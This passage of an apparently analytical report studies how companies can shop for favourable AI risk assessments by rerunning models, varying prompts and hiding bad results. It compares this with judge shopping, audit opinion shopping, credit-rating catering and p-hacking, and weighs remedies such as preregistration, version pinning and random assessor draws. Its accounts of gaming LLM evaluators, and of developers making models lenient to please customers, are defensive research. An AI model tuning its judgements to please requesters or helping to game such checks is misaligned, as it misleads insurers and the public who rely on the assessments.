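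Felgenhauer and Schulte show that if runs are free, no amount of favourable evidence can persuade the receiver. Escudé (2019), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Endogenous Information*, studies an expert who can secretly learn anything at no cost but can prove only part of it. In every equilibrium where the expert influences the decision, she reveals everything she learned. Felgenhauer and Schulte's sender can't persuade the receiver through full disclosure, because it can't prove that it has shown every result.

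Low costs do harm because the person running the experiments benefits from only one answer. Felgenhauer and Schulte also consider a researcher who can publish whether the hypothesis turns out true or false, provided the evidence is strong enough. That researcher argues for whichever side has more support, so cheap experiments don't weaken the evidence, but they do make the research more worthwhile. A company that wanted an accurate figure for setting its own safety budget would be in a similar position.

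These results assume a receiver who does the calculation. A naive receiver still accepts a single "low risk" report at 75% as runs get cheaper, and so loses more. There is also an equilibrium in which the receiver assumes that every favourable result conceals an unfavourable one. Senders then have no reason to collect evidence, so the receiver never sees anything that would change its mind.

### When assessors agree, there is little to shop for

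The 51% figure for ten runs depends on the runs being independent. If the assessor gives the same answer every time for a particular battery, nine extra runs change nothing, and a favourable report still means a 75% chance that the battery is safe. Suppose the assessor does this for half of all batteries, safe and unsafe alike, and answers independently on each run for the rest. A favourable report chosen from ten runs then means a 60% chance that the battery is safe, the same as when half the companies are honest.

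If risk ratings were as stable as the verdicts in Ayyagari's pilot, where 80% never changed over ten runs, a report selected from ten reruns would be worth about 68%. But a company can avoid the correlation between runs by switching models or prompts. Correlation also means an honest company gains less from disclosing ten runs, since nine may only repeat the first.

*Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) presents a model of credit ratings in which the central variable is how much assessors disagree. An issuer can see several agencies' ratings before an auction and disclose only the most favourable. The issuer has little reason to shop when the asset is simple, because the agencies' ratings are similar, but if the asset is complex enough, the ratings differ so much that shopping is profitable.

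This can happen even if every agency is unbiased. By the earlier formula for normal errors, the higher of two independent ratings is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high. If the errors for a simple bond have a standard deviation of a tenth of a rating grade, the issuer gains about a twentieth of a grade, which may not be worth the second agency's fee. If the errors for a complicated security have a standard deviation of one grade, the issuer gains more than half a grade.

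Whether rating shopping raises prices depends on the investors. Those who take the disclosed rating at face value will overpay, most of all for complex assets. Those who expect shopping will bid less, but to set the right discount they need to know how much agencies tend to disagree about that kind of asset, and a new kind may have little history to learn from. An insurer has the same problem with a new cell chemistry. AI models may disagree more about it than about a familiar design, and the insurer has no past cases from which to measure the disagreement.

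### When honest reporting is stable

Honest reporting is stable if a company gains nothing by shopping while everyone else is honest. It is not stable when runs are free and hidden, because a company gains the most from shopping when the insurer trusts every report.

The most direct solution is to let the insurer see every run. Ten visible runs would nearly settle the battery question, and the company couldn't gain by leaving out the bad ones. But the insurer also needs to know how the company designed the runs. *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification* (Felgenhauer 2017) models a receiver who has to pay to check the design of the experiment behind a result. In that model, communication breaks down if the sender can use any design, even when every outcome is public. A complete log of ten runs with a slanted prompt would help only if the insurer studied the prompt.

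Charging a high fee for each official run would also work in theory. A fee of $40,000 would limit the battery company to one run, because after a "high risk" answer the next run would be worth only $37,500 to it. But honest companies would have to pay the fee too. If the company can use the same model elsewhere for $3.50, it can also test prompts and evidence files there and pay for an official run only once it expects to pass.

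A company could also publicly commit to one assessment before running it, but this helps less if it can still make other runs in secret. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies this situation. If the receiver knows the maximum number of extra experiments, the sender can prove that it is hiding nothing by making all of them uninformative and showing the results. For example, a company known to have five spare runs could use them on irrelevant questions and file all five answers.

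When the receiver is unsure of the maximum, the sender may lose part of the benefit of committing. Suppose the insurer can refuse cover or offer it at a high or standard premium, and the public assessment leads to the high premium. The company has a reason to run a decisive test in secret and reveal the result only if it is good. The insurer knows this, so it treats silence after the public assessment as evidence against the company. Dai and colleagues show that if the receiver thinks many different maximums are reasonably likely, every equilibrium can leave the sender worse off than if it could promise to stop.

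If the insurer can only accept or refuse, a public assessment may be enough, because a company that has already been accepted gains nothing from further runs. But this only works if an unfavourable result proves that the battery is unsafe. A "high risk" answer from the example assessor leaves a 12.5% chance that the battery is safe, so the company could still gain by trying again.

In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) are more optimistic than Dai and colleagues about senders whose number of experiments is unknown. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to what the receiver may believe after an unexpected disclosure. Arieli and Stewart's definition of equilibrium allows the receiver to disregard even conclusive proof if it is unexpected, which can remove the sender's incentive to look for it. Dai and colleagues don't allow the receiver to disregard such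 proof, which seems more realistic for an insurer shown proof that a battery is safe.

Penalties can replace commitment if there is a real chance of detection. A company holding a shopped report gains $100,000 by filing it. If the insurer catches one such company in twenty, the penalty must exceed $2 million to deter filing. A legal duty with weak enforcement may achieve little. Dai and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose results were due to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019. Sponsors met the one-year deadline for only 40.9% of those trials.

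To detect shopping, the insurer also has to commit to a certain number of checks, even when it expects them all to find nothing. If the penalty deters every company, an insurer that has to pay for fruitless checks will be tempted to stop, and companies that notice can start shopping again.

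## What happened when courts, ratings, audits and science faced the same problem

Courts, auditors, credit rating agencies and scientists faced this selection problem long before language models existed, and researchers have tested some of their remedies. The settings differ in what the interested party chooses and in whether others can see the options it rejected.

| Setting | What the interested party chooses | Who can see the rejected options |
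|---|---|---|
| Court cases | The court, and sometimes the judge | Everyone, because the list of courts is public |
| Expert witnesses | The expert who testifies | Usually only the side that hired them |
| Company audits | The auditor | Investors see the change of auditor, but not the opinion the old one would have given |
| Credit ratings | Which agencies' ratings to publish | The issuer and the agencies |
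| Research | The analysis or outcome to report | Usually only the researchers |
| AI risk assessments | The assessor, prompt, run and evidence | Usually only the requester |

### Choosing a court or a judge

A plaintiff can often sue in more than one court and will pick the most favourable. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* describes this as an accepted strategy, which defendants can fight by objecting to the court or moving the case. Defendants can see which court the plaintiff chose and which others were available. The plaintiff normally gets only one judgment, so forum shopping is more like choosing a lenient assessor in advance than running one assessor twenty times.

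The choice of court seems to affect who wins. Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg found in 1995 that plaintiffs in federal civil cases won 58% of the time when the case stayed where they had filed it, but only 29% of the time when a judge transferred it. Transferred cases may have been weaker from the start. Steinberg rejected almost all of their conclusions in *Simplifying the Choice of Forum* (1997). Eisenberg and Clermont (1997) replied in a paper with the same title that they had since found forum effects in other contexts.

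Choosing an individual judge is more controversial, and the usual remedy is random assignment. Most of the 94 US federal district courts use it, but some of these courts have divisions with only one judge, so a plaintiff who files there knows who will hear the case. Until July 2022, anyone who filed a patent case in Waco, Texas, could count on getting Judge Albright. The district then began spreading new Waco patent cases across its twelve judges. According to Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn’t Materialize*, Albright's share of the district's patent cases fell from over 90% in the first half of the year to 38% in August.

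Bloomberg Law's *West Texas Still Tops Patent Venues, Even After Cases Randomized* counted 127 of 308 new patent cases assigned to him after the order. That is about 41%, compared with about 8% under an even split. Much of the difference came from an exception, made for efficiency, that still sent him cases related to ones he already had. Random assignment greatly reduced the plaintiffs' choice of judge, but this exception preserved some of it.

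In March 2024 the federal judiciary extended random assignment to cases that seek to block or compel state or federal action, as U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) explains. Within days, the judiciary's leaders said they could not force district courts to comply, according to ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'*.

Random assignment also fails if a litigant can try again for a different judge. In 2022, two teams of lawyers were challenging an Alabama law on gender-affirming care when the court reassigned both cases to one judge. Each team dropped its case within two hours, and one filed a new case in another district with new plaintiffs. Three of the lawyers later received sanctions. Law360's *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al* (2025) reports that seven law professors asked the appeals court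 to overturn the sanctions, arguing that federal law does not forbid judge shopping. Two of the lawyers were still fighting the sanctions in January 2026 (Maher, 2026, *Attys Rip Judge-Shopping Sanctions As Bid To 'Rewrite' Rules*). The judges could see what had happened because both filings were on the public record.

### Choosing an expert witness

A party to an American lawsuit can consult several experts and call only the most helpful one. Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, points out an inconsistency in the federal rules. If one expert repeats a soil test until it gives the desired result, the other side can have the testimony excluded. But no rule stops a lawyer from hiring several experts who each run the test once, although the chance of getting the desired result is the same. If a test misses contamination 25% of the time, a defendant with contaminated soil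 who hires ten experts has a 94% chance of getting at least one clean result. The rules also protect experts who don't testify from almost all questioning by the other side.

The judge Richard Posner suggested making lawyers name every expert they had approached. Gelbach argues that this would discourage lawyers from hiring several experts but would not end the practice, because a favourable second opinion can help even if the jury also hears the first. Courts could refuse to hear any expert after the first, but they would then lose useful information.

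Robertson (2010), in *Blind Expertise*, proposed a different remedy, in which an intermediary picks a qualified expert, for example at random from a screened list, and the expert gives an opinion without knowing which side asked for it. If the opinion is unfavourable, the party can keep it private and hire an ordinary expert or settle. If the party uses a blinded opinion at trial, it must disclose every other blinded opinion it obtained on the same question. Parties have a reason to use the procedure voluntarily because juries should find a blinded expert more convincing.

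In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum tested that last assumption by showing 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial. Robertson reports that blinding made experts more credible and improved outcomes for the side that used it. This is evidence that jurors trust blinded experts, but it doesn't show that verdicts become more accurate. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* describes a version in which the intermediary also swears that it consulted only one blinded expert, though this doesn't cover ordinary experts whom the party consulted beforehand.

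*The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, Robertson's reply to Gelbach, argues that lawyers seldom need to try many experts because they can usually predict from past cases what an expert will say. One study of birth injury lawsuits found that only 21% of frequent witnesses came close to working equally for both sides. Trying another expert is also expensive, since the expert needs several hours to learn the case and both expert and lawyer charge hundreds of dollars an hour.

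Only the first half of this argument applies to AI. A company can learn which models are lenient, as lawyers learn which experts favour defendants, but it can also afford to keep asking. Robertson's protocol would stop the company from choosing the assessor or revealing what it wants. But the company could still try similar models privately first, as it could with official runs that carry a fee.

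### Changing auditors

A company that expects an unfavourable audit opinion can replace its auditor. Comparing opinions before and after the change doesn't show whether this works, because a company that gets an equally critical opinion after switching may still have avoided a worse one from its old auditor.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, used data on British companies to model how the chance of an unfavourable audit opinion depends on a company's circumstances and on whether it changes auditor. The model gives each company two probabilities, one for keeping its auditor and one for switching. If companies shop successfully, they should tend to make the choice with the lower probability. Lennox found that they did, and estimated that they would have received unfavourable opinions more often had they made the opposite choice.

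Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals in the United States between 1996 and 1998. Those dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, perhaps because companies waited until they could tell what the auditor was likely to conclude. No company received opinions from both its old and new auditors, so the 17% is only as reliable as the model's predictions of the missing opinions.

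Companies may also be able to shop without changing audit firms. Chen, Peng and colleagues, in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, found that Chinese companies influenced which partner at the firm handled their audit. In Spain, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that companies shopped successfully between firms but not between partners. A rule that fixed only the audit firm might therefore work in Spain but not in China. Similarly, an insurer that names an AI model but lets the company choose the version and the prompt may still leave it much room to shop.

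### Credit ratings and catering

In the ratings-shopping model described earlier, the agencies are unbiased and the issuer hides the ratings it dislikes. Under this model, a security with only one published rating should be riskier than one with two equally good ratings, because the missing rating may have been worse.

Collateralized debt obligations pool debts and divide the payments into slices called tranches, the safest of which are rated AAA. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that tranches with AAA ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than tranches that only one of the two had rated, even though investors had paid extra for tranches with both ratings.

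Griffin and colleagues concluded that rating agencies catered to issuers. When a competitor used more lenient assumptions, an agency adjusted its rating upward beyond what its own model supported. Later downgrades reflected those adjustments, which suggests that the agencies were not simply correcting for something their models missed.

Issuers may also have shopped for ratings. In other data on structured securities, tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as the shopping model predicts. Collateralized loan obligations, a related type of security, showed more signs of catering before 2007 and more signs of shopping afterwards.

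The two problems need different remedies. A rule that requires issuers to publish every rating will expose the bad ones they hide. But if the agencies cater to issuers, there may be no bad rating to publish. AI developers could likewise make a model more lenient to attract customers who want low risk estimates. A complete record of one company's runs would not reveal this, because all the runs would be lenient.

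### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors and rating agencies usually depend on the companies they judge for their income, and reforms have mostly kept this arrangement. In 2002, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but that year's reform did not include it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested such a reform with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

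Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year. The rules already included safeguards. Audit teams needed certification, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

Audit prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

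The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Half stayed in the usual system, and a random half switched to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
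- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants in the usual system, whose auditors had no warning. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors apparently wrote down a safe number without measuring, even when the true reading would have pleased the client more.

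The table covers all the pollutants. Its figures are approximate because they come from the study's regression estimates.

| System | Auditors' readings within the limit | Back-check readings within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 85% | 56% |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% |

The reform cut the gap between the two sets of readings from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the reformed one, so better reporting didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

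Actual pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and most came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

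Since the four changes were tested together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests it helped, but the auditors of all the reformed plants moved to the new pay at the same time. The researchers also warn that the back-checkers might have started colluding with auditors if the system had lasted longer. They estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, benefits of $7,300.

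Battery insurers could copy much of this by choosing the assessor, paying for runs from a common fund and checking a random sample of files. The back-checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat a second team could measure the same chimney, but a second AI assessment of a new battery is only another estimate and may share the first one's errors.

### P-hacking and registered trials

P-hacking is probably the closest precedent for rerunning an assessor, since researchers can try many analyses in private and with little effort. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated thousands of experiments in which the treatment had no effect, and measured how often a researcher who took some common liberties would find a statistically significant one. A researcher who ran a single planned analysis would find one 5% of the time.

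| What the researcher does | False positives |
|---|---|
| Measures two related outcomes and reports either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Tests 20 people per group, then adds 10 more per group if the result isn't significant | 7.7% |
| Tries adjusting for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Runs three conditions and may drop one | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The three tests in the first row are correlated, so their false positive rate is lower than the roughly 14% that three independent tests would have given. Combining different kinds of choice gives the researcher many more chances, as changing both the model and the prompt does for someone shopping for an AI assessment.

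The researchers also ran a real experiment to show how absurd the results could be. Students listened to either the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or another tune, and the researchers recorded their ages. By choosing what to measure, what to adjust for and when to stop collecting data, they got a statistically significant result that the song had made its listeners almost a year and a half younger.

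Clinical researchers now guard against this by registering a trial's main outcome before they know the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later, after registration had become standard.

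This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the difference. For example, if ordinary care had improved, a new drug would have had less room to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, because the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and industry sponsorship was unrelated to the results.

A better reason to credit registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the 25 could have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate. Even so, the comparison can't show how much of the fall in the success rate was due to registration.

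### How AI assessments differ from these precedents

Registration is harder to evade in a large heart trial than in an AI assessment. Nobody can secretly treat thousands of patients and register the trial only after it has worked. But the battery company could run a hundred assessments in an afternoon, choose the configuration that gave the lowest risk estimates, and register it the next morning.

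Reruns of one model also vary less than the opinions of different experts, which limits how much a company can gain from rerunning the model and how much an insurer can learn by doing the same.

On the other hand, insurers can repeat AI assessments in ways that are impossible with people. A judge can't hear a case twice with no memory of the first hearing, and Lennox had to estimate what the other auditor would have said. An insurer with the battery file can give it to the assessors the company didn't use. It can also rerun the company's prompt a hundred times, or remove one sentence and see how much the answer changes.

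Such checks cost little, so an insurer could apply them to every file. Gujarat's back-checkers, by contrast, had to visit each plant and covered only a fifth of the readings. Software can also automatically save the exact prompt, settings and answer of every run. But an insurer can repeat a run only while the provider still offers that version of the model, and the log from one account will not include runs the company made on another.

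## Registering the assessment in advance and fixing the assessor version

An insurer can limit shopping by making the company commit to a method before anyone sees an answer. A preregistered protocol is a time-stamped record of that commitment, much like the registration of a clinical trial. If the battery company had registered a plan to do twenty runs and report the median, it would have had to file 4.0% instead of 1.1%.

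### What the protocol has to specify

If the protocol leaves a choice open, the company can make that choice after seeing the answers. For the battery, the entries might be:

| Field | Entry for the battery |
|---|---|
| Question and scale | Probability, in per cent, of at least one fire causing death or serious injury in the first year on sale, with any charger |
| Evidence file | Every document supplied, in order, and every test whose results are missing |
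| Assessor and version | The provider's exact identifier for the model |
| Prompt | The full text, including any standing instructions |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limit and tools |
| Number of runs | 20, all on one named day |
| Invalid outputs | Any answer without a single number from 0 to 100: rerun once, then drop it and report the drop |
| Combining rule | Median of all valid answers |
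| Permitted deviations | A named substitute if the provider withdraws the model first; any other change needs a new protocol |

The rule for invalid outputs can reintroduce selection. If an assessor often gives no number when its reasoning has identified a serious hazard, dropping those runs would leave mostly reassuring answers. The insurer therefore needs to know how many runs the company dropped.

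The company can't control some settings. For example, GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The checklist in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends registering at least three paraphrases of the prompt, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording.

Plans often have to change, and a change is most suspicious if someone had already seen results. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether language models act on their own moral judgements, lists seventeen amendments to its plan and sorts them by whether any model data existed at the time. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) has a stricter registration, which allows one change of graphics card and driver before the replication runs and requires the study to stop after any later change.

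A protocol may also set a standard that no assessor can meet. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, required an LLM judge to rank ten candidates identically 99% of the time when they repeated a request the next day. The rankings matched 78% of the time, which ended the project. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have shown that the standard could not be met. The battery company could run its pilot on older batteries to learn how much the answers vary without seeing any answers about the new battery.

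The insurer also needs proof of when the protocol was written. Researchers often publish a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters a single character of it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes software that recalculates the hash at every edit and rejects silent changes. But a hash doesn't show when someone wrote the file. The dates in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) come from the researchers' own records, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had ever switched on the software meant to block publication without prior registration. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) used outside timestamping services, which is safer. The battery company could also simply send its protocol to the insurer.

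### Secret trials before registration

If the assessor is already on sale, the battery company can pick its configuration in private trials before registering it, and can then follow the protocol exactly.

Registering more runs doesn't correct for choosing the prompt through private testing. The illustrative assessor from the section on best-of-N selection typically gives 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds between prompts. Suppose the company privately tests 20 prompts, averaging many runs of each to remove variation between runs. The prompt with the lowest result will give about 6.0% on average. Whether the company then registers 20 runs of that prompt or 200, their median will also be near 6.0%.

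### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to prevent such trials:

1. Develop the prompt and settings on current models.
2. Register them, along with a rule that defines which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a provider releases an eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on the first one.

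The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. It could specify model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score. The protocol should also state how many invalid outputs disqualify a model.

The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. Public language models were not yet widely available, so they assumed that every "AI" label was wrong. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person ate fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and they ate fewer calories on the second day about half the time.

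The researchers ran 20 models from four providers with 11 configurations, including leading prompts, worked examples, high temperatures and batches of ten items. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it pushed the result at least three percentage points above the true value. They also checked whether the same configuration worked on the next model released.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
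|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% "AI" | 50% "second day" |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

A requester wouldn't pick a hack at random, so Thomas and colleagues tried two strategies for choosing one. The first registers the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model, and the second registers the configuration that has worked most often so far. At least 60% of the hacks failed with either strategy. When they considered one provider's models at a time, at least 50% failed, although some of those groups were very small.

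They also followed their own protocol, which they registered on 25 March 2026. xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, GPT-5.4, six failed on Grok, but four that had failed on GPT-5.4 worked on Grok. A researcher who could have tried Grok before committing would have found those four, so waiting for a newer model gives little protection unless the researcher commits beforehand.

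The protocol didn't hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day was lower more often, the next model confirmed the effect about as reliably as a second measurement with the same model did.

Many of the food diary hacks were probably luck. With 100 pairs, a result has to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 did. In the published results, 24% of all usable configurations reached 53%, compared with 27% of those that had reached it on the previous model. An earlier success was therefore almost no help in predicting the next one. For peer reviews the figures are 12% and 26%, so some of those configurations had an effect that carried over. The protocol removes lucky results as well as real hacks, but the 72.7% is weak evidence that it would stop a prompt with a strong and consistent effect.

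Both tasks required a choice between two labels, and the experiment didn't test estimates of risk. For a normally distributed estimate, the expected gain on the new model is

gain = ρ × *s* × e(N)

where *s* is the standard deviation between prompts and ρ is the correlation between the two models' reactions to wording. If ρ is 0.3, the prompt that gave 6.0% on the old model will give about 8.6% on the new one. The true value of ρ is unknown for risk assessments. Messing's safety judges had almost no reaction to wording in common, which suggests a low value, but the gain and loss framings described earlier pushed most models in the same direction.

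### Gaps in the next-model protocol

About one hack in four carried over, and a selective evidence file would probably mislead the new model as easily as the old ones.

The company could also register several configurations in secret and report only the one that works. If each has an independent 27% chance of carrying over, registering five gives the company a 79% chance of at least one success. Public registries try to prevent this. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, the AsPredicted registry flags very similar registrations and links those filed within days of each other. An insurer could accept only protocols filed with it directly and require a result for each one.

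The obvious drawback is delay. During the study period, someone who registered on a random day would have waited a median of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5 for the next release. The longest gap between releases, over the winter, was 49 days. Such a wait might be acceptable before a product launch, but a regulator deciding whether to recall batteries that are already catching fire can't wait. A new model also has no track record, so nobody knows yet how severe its ratings tend to be.

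Some requesters may be able to try a model before its release. An AI company that assesses its own product is the clearest case, so the eligibility rule should exclude models from the requester and its partners.

### What fixing a version does and does not fix

If the decision can't wait, the protocol has to identify an existing model by a name that will always refer to that model. Some names are aliases, which a provider can redirect to a different model. OpenAI updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" in June, August, October and November 2026. A company that registered "chat-latest" in September could have run the assessment before and after the October update and used the lower estimate without breaking its protocol.

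Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model identifier refers to one fixed version, but some older short names, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5", are aliases for the latest dated version. A reader can't tell the two kinds apart by name, because "claude-sonnet-4-6" has the same form but refers to a single version.

Fixing the assessor version fixes only the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anthropic warns that changes to the surrounding software, such as safety filters, occasionally alter a model's behaviour slightly. In September 2026 OpenAI repaired a fault that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised customers to repeat image-based evaluations. An assessment based on photographs of damaged cells could have given a different result after the repair.

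The technical details that a provider returns with each answer may not reveal a change. In the test where only 78% of rankings matched the next day, all the identifying details Zhu and Zhang recorded had stayed the same. Later tests suggested that the model hadn't changed either, because repeats on the same day agreed about as often (80.5%) as repeats on different days (80.0%). Chance variation on shared servers was enough to explain the mismatches. An insurer who reruns the company's request and gets a different answer therefore can't conclude that the company or the provider changed anything.

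The insurer could run its own copy of a model whose developer has published the weights. Zhu and Zhang tried this with software designed to give the same result however many requests arrive at once. Rankings matched 98.7% of the time on a quiet server, but only 89.3% on a busy one. The busy-server figure is just above the range of 74% to 88% that they found for four commercial providers. Its own copy would at least protect the insurer from losing access to the model.

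Providers regularly withdraw old model versions. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, having given six months' notice, and may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice and acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparisons. An insurance policy may still be in force after the assessor version it relied on has been withdrawn. If the battery it covers then causes a fire and the parties go to court, they may be unable to repeat the assessment.

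### Testing whether the assessor has changed

The best evidence on version changes comes from Sunkavalli's preregistered audit of twelve essay-scoring models, published in August 2026. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same 977 essays. On the exam's 1,000-point scale, a positive change means the newer model was more lenient.

| Older and newer model | Change in average score |
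|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and their direction was unpredictable, even within the Sonnet family. A protocol that specifies only "Claude Sonnet" would let a requester choose between versions that differ by up to 133 points. Sunkavalli reached every model through one platform, so changes in its software may explain part of the differences.

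To detect changes during the study, Sunkavalli had each model score the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at the start, between the two collection days and at the end. These identity checks revealed that Sonnet 4 had stopped responding partway through because its provider had restricted access to older models, but a failed request would also have revealed that. The checks found no silent change in any model, so the audit doesn't show how well they would catch one. Sonnet 4 completed only one check, less than three minutes before its last essay, so its identity at the start is unconfirmed.

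Sunkavalli also calculated how many essays someone would need to rescore to detect a new version. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms about 5% of the time. The fifth, a 19-point change, required about 100 essays.

An insurer could do the same with old battery files. If the differences between two versions' answers for the same battery have a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, 20 files would usually be enough to detect a shift of about 0.2, such as a fall from 10% to 8.3%. The insurer should keep these files private, because a provider or company that knew them could keep the answers for them the same.

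The audit has the same dating problem as other registrations. Sunkavalli kept the original protocol in a personally controlled record and uploaded a copy to a public archive only after collecting the data. Outsiders can confirm that the two files match, but not when Sunkavalli wrote the protocol.

### Is a fixed assessor outdated or too familiar?

A regulator that approved one model for several years would soon be relying on an outdated assessor. But newer models are not always better at a particular task. When Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5, the typical difference from the human essay scores rose from 170 points to 243. When Nova 2 Lite replaced Nova Lite, it fell from 216 to 165. The human scores are an imperfect standard because they came from websites where students submit practice essays, but these changes are still a reason for a regulator to test an update before adopting it.

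The regulator could fix the model version for each assessment and change the approved model on announced dates. At each change, it could run both versions on the same past cases and publish the difference. In Sunkavalli's data, a correction based on 100 essays removed, on average, almost all of the 133-point gap between the Sonnet versions, but the models still disagreed about particular essays. After a similar correction for Nova Lite, 26% of essays still fell on the wrong side of a 600-point pass mark.

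A company's familiarity with the assessor is harder to deal with. The longer a company knows which model will assess its battery, the more prompts and evidence files it can try on that model. Changing the model often shortens the time available, but if each test takes only minutes, a company can still run many of them in a month.

### Secret prompts, random draws and assignment by the reader

The insurer can also take some of the choices away from the company. It could write the prompt itself and keep it secret, or draw the assessor at random from an approved list.

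To estimate roughly how much each arrangement helps, suppose the company tests 20 prompts on every assessor it can reach and submits the prompt with the lowest average answer. As before, the typical answer is 10%, the standard deviation between prompts is 0.3 and the correlation between models is 0.3.

| Arrangement | What the company can test in advance | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Company names a typical assessor | That assessor | 6.0% |
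| Random draw from ten approved assessors | All ten | 7.3% |
| First eligible assessor released later | Ten current assessors | 7.8% |
| Insurer writes a secret prompt | Nothing, as far as wording goes | 10% |

The random draw helps less than one might expect because the company can look for a prompt that works fairly well on the whole list. The next-model protocol has much the same weakness, since a prompt tested on ten current models carries over to the next model better than one tuned to a single model, which would give 8.6%.

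The draw must also be final. If the standard deviation of severity across models is 0.4 and the company can withdraw and reapply until it has had three draws, the lowest answer will average 7.3% even with a neutral prompt. Nobody should be able to predict or influence the draw, either. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* offers an example, since the researchers sealed their protocol before generating the random numbers that assigned their samples. The insurer and the company could agree on a list and then use the result of a public lottery held the following day to draw from it.

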